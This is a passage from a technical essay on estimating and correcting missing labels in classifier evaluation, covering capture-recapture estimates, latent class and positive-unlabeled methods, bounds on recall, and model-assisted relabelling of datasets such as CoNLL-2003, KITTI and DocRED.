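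We also can't use the estimate to detect that B's measured recall is too high. Dividing B's 135 finds by 145 gives 93%, the same recall B had against the labels. The two figures match for any classifier, because n₂ divided by n₁n₂/m is m/n₁.

Estimates based on overlap have been too low in practice. For the two readings of ordinary mammograms in the Oslo screening trial described earlier, the formula gives about 180 cancers, but the trial found 230. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines in 1998 to estimate the size of the web. They recognised that their estimate was a lower bound, because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004 Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others, and got an estimate roughly 2.5 times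 the original.

The usual margin of error doesn't cover this problem. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search and a search by meaning flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 prediction markets, with 30 in common. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives

(49 + 1)(56 + 1)/(30 + 1) − 1 = 90.9,

with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. That interval reflects only chance. The two searches probably favour the same markets, so the paper uses the result as a sign that both searches miss some rather than as a count. If two searches tend to find different things, the error goes the other way and the estimate is too high.

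A random sample can guarantee independence. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, wanted to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in the Atlanta area. Existing reports identified some, but possibly with errors. The researchers drew 200 patients at random from the registry, and trained staff checked their medical records. The estimated total is

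(precision of the existing reports × number of reports) + (cases found only in the sample / share of patients sampled).

The same formula works when the existing list combines the results of several searches, however strongly their misses are related, as long as the random sample is drawn independently of them. For classifier A, a team could pool the 214 items with a flag or a label, find 194 positives among them, and sample 5% of all 10,000 items. Each positive found only in the sample would add 20 to the estimated total. This is another audit sample, with the same weakness when positives are rare.

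### Inferring the truth and the error rates together

Latent class models treat the true label of each item as unknown and estimate it along with each labeler's error rates. In 1979 Dawid and Skene developed such a model for doctors who disagree about patients. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes it as the starting point for much of the later work on conflicting labels.

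The calculation can start from a simple guess at the true labels, such as the majority label for each item. It uses that guess to estimate how often each reviewer recognises positives and negatives, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is positive. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose that three reviewers each have a recall of 70% and a specificity of 98%, and that 4% of items are positive. For an item that only one of them marks, the two possibilities are

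- positive: 0.04 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0025
- negative: 0.96 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0184

so the item has about a 12% chance of being positive. If two reviewers mark it, the chance is 94%. A majority vote would give the same labels here, but the model also gives less weight to a reviewer who often disagrees with the others.

The model needs enough data to determine all its unknowns. Three reviewers have three recalls and three specificities, which together with the prevalence makes seven unknowns. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these supply seven independent numbers, since they must add up to 100%. Two reviewers have five unknowns but supply only three numbers. In 1980 Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations, which makes six unknowns and six numbers. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists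 their assumptions:

- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same recall and specificity in both.
- The tests' errors are independent once one knows whether the animal has the disease.

Under these assumptions, the share of animals positive on both tests is

r₁r₂p + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − p),

and similar formulas give the other combinations. One also has to assume that the tests do better than chance, because swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout would fit the data equally well.

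For human reviewers, the first two assumptions conflict. People miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare, so reviewers are unlikely to have the same recall in two populations with different prevalences.

The assumption that reviewers' errors are independent is an even bigger problem. Suppose that three reviewers raise no false alarms and each finds 70% of the positives, but a fifth of the positives are undetectable to all three. Among 1,000 items with 40 positives, all three miss the same eight, and each finds 28 of the other 32. The model cannot distinguish the eight from negatives, so it would estimate 32 positives and a recall of 28/32 = 87.5% for each reviewer. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, so no test of the model's fit could reveal the mistake.

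*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often fail together because they measure the same substance or because mild cases are harder for all of them to detect. Newer models allow for such links, but the analyst has to know which tests are linked. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that ignoring the links biased the estimates and made the intervals unreliable, but the results were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. The study recommends allowing for links among positives even when they are only possible, since doing so reduces precision only slightly.

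Language models may be especially prone to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine of them label about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. A model that assumed independence would be almost certain of those 51 wrong answers. Some of the 51 may instead be faults in the reference labels, as in Guo's image study. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much training data and so many training methods that their errors can be related in any way. Dawid and Skene's approach then no longer gives a single answer, only a range.

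When a team uses such a model to score a classifier, it should leave out the classifier's own labels. Su describes a project from 1994 in which scientists marked volcanoes on radar images of Venus, where nobody could check the answers on the ground. To test one scientist, the researchers estimated the truth from all the other scientists' labels. This prevents a labeller's own labels from influencing the standard used to score them, but it doesn't help if all the scientists overlook the same faint volcanoes.

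### When some positives have labels and the rest is unknown

In many datasets, some items have a positive label and nobody has checked the others. The unchecked items include the patients with no recorded diagnosis in the myelofibrosis study and the unreviewed runs in METR's MALT dataset. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), Elkan and Noto showed how to estimate the number of positives in such data, assuming that every positive has the same chance, c, of being labeled, whatever its features.

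Their method trains a model to predict which items have a label. Its output for an item should be c multiplied by the probability that the item is positive. For an obvious positive, that probability is 1 and the output is c. Elkan and Noto therefore estimate c by averaging the model's outputs for labelled positives held out of training. In the 10,000-item example, c is the reviewers' recall. If the average is 0.7, the estimated number of positives is 140/0.7 = 200. A's precision rises from the measured 63% to 0.63/0.7 = 90%, and its measured recall of 90% does not change.

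The method can overestimate or underestimate the number of positives. If positives are hard to tell from negatives, so that a typical positive has only an 80% chance of being one given its features, the average output is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the estimated total is too high, at 250. If the reviewers label every conspicuous positive and no inconspicuous ones, a good model will learn to make the same distinction. Its average output will be close to 1, and the estimated number of missing positives will be close to zero. Reviewers are probably closer to this second case than to labelling positives at random.

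Later methods correct more of the scores but start from the same assumption. Rearranging the formula from Jain and colleagues for the measured false positive rate gives

true false positive rate = (measured rate − m × recall) / (1 − m),

where m is again the share of positives among the items without a positive label. For A, m is 0.6%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 0.2%. But small errors in m matter a great deal. If a team puts it at 0.4%, A's corrected precision is 81%, and at 0.8% it is over 98%. At 0.9%, the corrected false positive rate is negative.

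Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2019) let the chance of a label depend on an item's features, such as the length of a document. They weight each labelled positive by the inverse of its chance of being labelled, much as in an audit sample, but the analyst has to estimate these chances because no auditor has set them. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of positive that never gets a label.

### Bounds that need no independence assumption

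A team that doesn't know how the classifier's misses relate to the reviewers' can calculate the best and worst cases. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a test's recall and specificity when the reference test's error rates are known. Suppose that reviewers add no wrong labels and that the classifier flags a of the labelled positives and misses c of them. It also flags b items without a label. If the reviewers missed M positives in total, the classifier may have found none of these, or as many as its b unlabelled flags allow. When the reviewers and the classifier have left more than M items unmarked, as here, its recall is therefore between

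a / (a + c + M) and (a + min(b, M)) / (a + c + M).

If reviewer recall is 70%, M is 60, and A's recall is between 63% (126/200) and 93% (186/200). B has only 20 unlabelled flags, so it found at most 20 of the 60, and its recall is between 65% and 75%. We can therefore tell, without re-checking any items, that B's measured recall of 92.9% is far too high.

| What the team knows or assumes | Classifier A's recall | Classifier B's recall |
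|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' and classifier's misses are independent | 90% | 92.9% |
| Reviewers' recall is between 60% and 80% | 54–93% | 56–86% |
| Reviewers' recall is 70% | 63–93% | 65–75% |
| Reviewers' recall is 70%, and somebody has correctly checked every flag | 90% | 67.5% |
| True recall | 90% | 67.5% |

Obradović applied the method to a rapid COVID-19 test. In the manufacturer's study, which used PCR results as the reference, the test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%. The bounds are narrow because the rapid test was rarely positive when PCR was negative, so it can't have found many infections that PCR missed.

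Extra assumptions narrow the bounds, but the narrower bounds can exclude the true value. Obradović considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference misses a case, the new test is at least as likely to miss it as to find it. This is plausible for two tests that use swabs from the same part of the nose. For A, it would lower the upper bound to (126 + 30)/200 = 78%, because A could find at most 30 of the 60 positives that the reviewers missed. A finds 54 of them, so the true figure is 90%.

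To turn the bounds into a single estimate, the team needs to know the reviewers' recall, and planted positives or later events give only a rough figure for it. The team then only has to check the flags. If the labels are reliable, this takes 20 checks for B and 74 for A, far fewer than the 1,650 in the audit above. Any error in the recall figure will also affect the estimate.

A team can compare two classifiers' recall without knowing the total number of positives. A found 180 positives and B found 135 in the same 10,000 items, so A's recall is a third higher than B's, no matter how many positives remain undiscovered.

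## Labelling in rounds with a model's help

Statistical correction estimates how many labels are missing, but it doesn't identify them. To repair the labels themselves, a team can use a model to pick out the items most likely to be mislabelled and ask people to check only those. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. People label the data.
2. The team trains a model on those labels.
3. The model predicts a label for every item, and the team lists the items where the prediction and the label conflict most strongly.
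4. People examine the listed items and decide each one.
5. The team corrects the labels, retrains the model and makes a new list.
6. The team repeats steps 3 to 5 until it meets a stopping rule.

The predictions in step 3 should come from a model that was not trained on the item it is labelling, because a model can memorise a wrong label and reproduce it. Teams usually split the data into parts, train a model on all but one, predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat this for each part.

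### Choosing the suspects

The simplest list ranks items by the model's confidence in a label other than the one assigned. But models are often less confident about some classes than others, so a single cut-off can miss most of the errors in a rare class.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the model's average predicted probability of j for items labelled j. An item with a different label is suspected of being a j if its predicted probability of j reaches that threshold. If an item reaches several thresholds, it is assigned to the most probable of those classes. Counting the suspected errors gives an estimate of how many items of each class carry each wrong label.

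Suppose a model gives labelled positives an average probability of 0.4 of being positive, and labelled negatives an average probability of 0.97 of being negative. An item labelled negative with a 0.45 probability of being positive is then suspect, even though the model gives it a higher probability of being negative.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, so, like Elkan and Noto's method, it can fail when reviewers mostly miss positives that are hard to spot. The errors it picks out can also differ from those that people recognise, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

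Another approach is to train several models and look for items where their predictions match each other but not the label. Desmond, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2020), in *Label Noise in Context*, planted plausible wrong labels in five collections of short texts. When items were flagged only if every model's prediction differed from the label, 65% of the flagged items were planted errors on average. Requiring the predictions to match each other as well raised this to 72%. Dropping flagged items whose label matched that of most similar texts raised it to 78%, but missed more errors.

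### Name labels in CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news articles in which annotators marked the names of people, organisations, places and other things. Developers have long used it to compare programs that find names. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (2020), Reiss, Xu and colleagues used three groups of 16 or 17 models to search it for errors. They deliberately chose models less accurate than the best available, because a model that matches the labels very closely also reproduces their mistakes.

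Reviewers began with the labels that every model in a group contradicted, then moved on to those that fewer models contradicted. They stopped when fewer than 20% of the labels on a list were wrong. One person checked each list and another audited the decisions. Of the 3,182 suspect labels, 850 (27%) were wrong, and the reviewers noticed another 470 errors nearby, for a total of 1,320 errors among 35,089 labels.

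The test set contained 421 of these errors. The best models of 2020 made about 400 apparent mistakes on it, so faulty labels could account for many of them. Another team had previously found 99 wrong labels in the test set while examining the mistakes of accurate models.

Missed labels were a minority of the errors. In almost half of the errors, the annotators had marked the right words but chosen the wrong type, such as labelling the city of Antwerp as an organisation.

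Reiss and colleagues rescored the 16 original competition entries and three newer models. Every F1 score fell, by 1.3 points at most, and the ranking hardly changed. Re-checking only a model's own disagreements with the labels can't lower its score, but this review could because it also covered other models' disagreements and nearby errors that reviewers noticed. After being retrained on corrected labels, the three newer models scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on the corrected test set than they originally had on the uncorrected one.

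Researchers still use this kind of loop. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a doctoral student labelled most of the data and later helped settle the suspected annotation errors. The student knew the labelling rules well, but may have repeated some of the original misreadings.

### Missed objects in images

A missing label is harder to find in a picture than a wrong one, because there is no label to check and somebody has to search the whole image. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested a loop called REC✓D ("rechecked") on pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. They trained two object detectors on 80% of the annotated images and ran them on the other 1,497. Several methods then scored how likely each detected box was to be a labelling error, and crowd workers answered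 short questions about the boxes. To find what the loop missed, the researchers also had crowd workers search all 1,497 images for pedestrians.

The original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. The new search found 398 more that were at least 25 pixels tall and outside the areas the annotators had marked to be ignored. The number of missing pedestrians ranged from 63 under the strictest criteria to 683 under the loosest, so it depends heavily on which figures count as pedestrians worth labelling.

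Most versions of the loop found 150 to 200 errors in no more time than the fastest way of drawing boxes by hand. But one detector had proposed only 186 of the 333 errors, and the other 260. Without a minimum size, up to 66% of the errors were missed. The detectors had learned from labels that left out small pedestrians, so they tended to miss them too.

Asking only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred more new errors than asking separately whether it contained a real human and what that person was doing. Some cheap versions of the process added more errors than they removed.

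In September 2026 the group published *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger re-annotation covering KITTI and three other datasets. Crowd workers marked objects in three passes, so that later workers could add what earlier ones had missed. Workers then drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people chose its class. Experts afterwards searched 500 or 600 images per dataset for objects missing from both the old and new labels.

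The researchers also used the new labels to test how well a model would have found the errors. Ranking a detector's apparent false positives by its confidence worked better than three specialised methods. The last two columns give the results of that ranking at the cut-off with the highest F1.

| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels | Suspects that were real errors | Errors that the ranking found |
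|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 57% | 62% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 37% | 54% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 38% | 51% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 28% | 44% |

Reviewing every apparent false positive, however low the detector's confidence, would have found at least 98% of the errors. But only 0.4% to 2% of the boxes reviewed would have been errors.

Many of the objects missing from the original labels are small or doubtful. The researchers compared the two sets of labels directly and counted 22,710 objects missing from KITTI's original labels. Only 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class probability of at least 0.8, based on the workers' votes. The 41.5% also includes objects in the areas marked to be ignored. Many of these "missing" objects therefore reflect a different labelling rule rather than an oversight.

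The new labels changed the ranking on KITTI. Grounding DINO, a detector not trained specifically on KITTI, rose from fourth of six to first. Its average precision, a score that combines precision at many levels of recall, increased from 29% to 39%. RT-DETR-L, the original leader, had been trained on KITTI's old labels and fell from 79% to 27%. Rankings on the other three datasets were mostly stable.

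### What happens when annotators start from a list

A model's suggestions can make the labels less complete if annotators only check the suggestions and don't look for what is missing. DocRED's annotators were supposed to delete wrong suggestions and add missing relations. Huang and colleagues had experts relabel 96 of the articles from scratch. In those articles, the original annotators had kept 1,167 suggested relations and added only 47, for a total of 1,214. The experts' completed set has 3,308, so the annotators had added about 2% of the relations missing from the suggestions.

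An annotator can check a suggested relation by looking at one pair of names, but finding a missing one could mean checking about 360 pairs in an average article, which took experts half an hour. An annotator who searched that thoroughly would save no time by having the list of suggested relations.

The relations that annotators added were easy to find. More than 70% involved something first mentioned in an article's opening three sentences, while the missing relations were spread almost evenly through the articles. About 45% of the added relations linked two names in the same sentence, compared with 20% of all missing relations. Huang and colleagues conclude that annotators picked a few obvious additions to look as if they had searched. But annotators who honestly added whatever they noticed would produce the same pattern, and nobody recorded how long they searched.

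The list also determined which kinds of relations were missing. In an article about the actor Michael Imperioli, the labels linked him to *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order*, but not to the less famous *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*. Half of the 18 relations involving him were missing, and annotators had added only one.

### How Re-DocRED repaired the labels

Tan and colleagues kept the list but improved the suggestions. For their revised dataset, Re-DocRED, they trained three programs on three-quarters of the articles at a time and merged the programs' predictions for the remaining quarter. Two people judged each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. The team also added relations that follow logically from others. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the second is also the first's sibling.

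In the first round, annotators accepted 79% of the suggestions, or 9.4 new relations per article. The team then retrained the programs on the corrected labels and ran a second round on only the 1,000 articles reserved for evaluation. The acceptance rate fell to 42.6%, but the accepted suggestions still added six relations per article.

Two rounds took 15 minutes per article, compared with 40 for labelling from scratch. Tan and colleagues also checked the relations that each method added to the 96 articles. They judged 76 of their own 2,067 additions to be wrong, and 293 of the 2,057 in the from-scratch set. In one article, the from-scratch labels listed former pupils' years at a school as their dates of birth and death. The team was judging its own work against a rival's, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it shows that labelling without suggestions also produces errors.

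Re-DocRED is probably still missing some relations. The training articles went through only one round and have 28.1 relations each, compared with 34.7 for the evaluation articles, which went through two. Both groups started with about 12 per article, so the training labels may lack at least a fifth of their relations. Nobody ran a third round on the evaluation articles to check for more.

Two later audits partly answer this. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) used ten logical rules to look for unlabelled facts that follow from the labelled ones. In 998 articles, these fell from 1.71 per 100 labelled facts in DocRED to 0.26 in Re-DocRED. But the rules could derive only 6.8% of the relations that Re-DocRED added, so they would miss most gaps of that kind.

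*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examined the apparent mistakes of two language models on a set of 17,284 labelled facts, about the size of Re-DocRED's development set. Judges found that 20.5% of Qwen's "wrong" facts and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's were supported by the source article but missing from the labels. Counting these as correct would raise precision from 42% to 54% for Qwen and from 31% to 42% for GPT-4.1. Most of the apparent mistakes were not missing labels. Some reflected different conventions, such as GPT-4.1's frequent use of a general "location" relation where the labels used a more specific one for administrative areas.

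### Pooling in search evaluation

People who evaluate search engines have dealt with this problem for decades, because nobody can judge every document in a large collection for every query. Organisers of evaluations such as TREC, run by the US standards agency NIST, therefore pool the top results from all participating systems and have people judge only those. Scores usually treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

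A system tested later can return relevant documents that nobody judged, and these count as mistakes. To estimate the penalty, researchers remove the documents that only one participant contributed to the pool and rescore that participant as if it were new. Suppose six of its top ten results are relevant, and it alone found two of those six. Its precision then falls from 60% to 40%. Systems from the same team often return similar results, so a stricter test removes all the documents that only that team contributed.

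When Justin Zobel ran such tests on TREC data in 1998, comparisons between systems appeared reliable, but recall was overestimated because many relevant documents had probably never been found. A small penalty is reassuring only if the participants search in different ways. If their methods are similar, leaving one out changes little, even when a different kind of system would find documents they all miss.

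Language models can now judge the documents left out of the pool. In TREC's 2024 evaluation of systems that search before writing an answer, the systems ranked in much the same order under a language model's judgements as under human ones. But if a search system used the same model to rank its results, the model would be partly judging its own output.

### Do the labels drift towards the model?

The same objection applies to any labels corrected with a model's help. The model affects which positives people find, and its suggestions can affect how they judge doubtful cases. If the team then retrains the model on the corrected labels and scores it against them, its score may rise because the labels have moved closer to its predictions.

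Suggestions sway people, though not in every task. Penquitt and colleagues had workers classify some objects both with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class's share of the votes was 16.8 percentage points higher when workers saw the suggestion. The difference was 7 points for Pascal VOC, and there was no increase for KITTI. These suggestions came from an earlier human step, but a model's suggestions could have the same effect.

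The risk is greater when models make most of the decisions. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined the votes of four models that read images and text with the original labels and error-detection tools. It weighted each source by how well it matched labels for 100 images, which the sources themselves had largely chosen by vote. The method reported missing labels in 469 of 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It gave one image a 54% chance of being a 9 and a 46% chance of being a 4. The image does not contain two digits, so these percentages describe the models' uncertainty. The combined labels matched crowd workers' labels for 98% of CIFAR-10 images but only 57% of ImageNet images. The paper attributes the ImageNet gap partly to the crowd task, which offered few possible labels per image.

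One response is to use several different kinds of model, so that reviewers don't see only one model's suggestions. Tan and colleagues checked whether the new labels favoured the programs that had suggested them by also scoring JEREX, which wasn't used in the labelling. Its F1 was 13.6 points higher on Re-DocRED than on DocRED, while the three programs that had supplied suggestions gained 14.2 to 14.4. With extra training data, the gap was slightly over a point. So the new labels may have favoured the programs that helped make them, but not by much. However, JEREX was trained on the same labels as the other programs and probably missed some of the same things.

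A stronger safeguard is a test set that people label without seeing any suggestions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, did not show annotators the outputs of the tested models. The study also recommends checking on a small sample that the model rarely rejects correct labels before using it to set priorities in a new dataset.

Teams should also keep every version of the labels, with a record of who or what proposed each change and who approved it. Otherwise, readers could mistake the jump in scores from DocRED to Re-DocRED for progress in the systems. After each correction, the team should rescore all the systems it compares, as Reiss and colleagues did, to see whether the ranking depends on the correction.

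### When to stop

Many teams stop when checking more suspects no longer seems worth the effort, as with the 20% rule for CoNLL-2003. This limits the work but gives little indication of how many errors remain. In the 10,000-item example, classifier B flags 20 unlabelled items, and five of these are missed positives. Reviewers would confirm a quarter of the suspects, and the next list would probably yield an even smaller share. They would then stop with 55 of the 60 missed labels still uncorrected.

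A more defensible rule combines the yield with a random audit of the items that no model has flagged and no reviewer has labelled positive. Before the first round, the team decides how much error in the final scores it can accept. It stops only when new corrections barely change the scores and the audit shows that the remaining missed labels could not cause more error than that.

Suppose the team has correctly checked all of classifier A's disagreements with the labels and wants to know whether A's recall is at least 80%. It is, as long as no more than 31 positives remain among the items with neither a flag nor a label. By the audit calculation in the previous section, the team can be 95% confident of this if it checks a random sample of about 950 of those items and finds no positives, provided the auditors recognise every positive they see. If the team finds one, it has to keep checking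 or accept a less certain answer.

A team that runs this test after every round has several chances to stop too early. With four rounds and a 5% risk each time, the total risk can reach 20%. To keep the total at 5%, each test can carry a risk of only 1.25%, which raises the required sample from about 950 items to about 1,400. The team should draw a new sample each time, have people label it without suggestions, and keep those labels out of the model's training until the final scores have been calculated.
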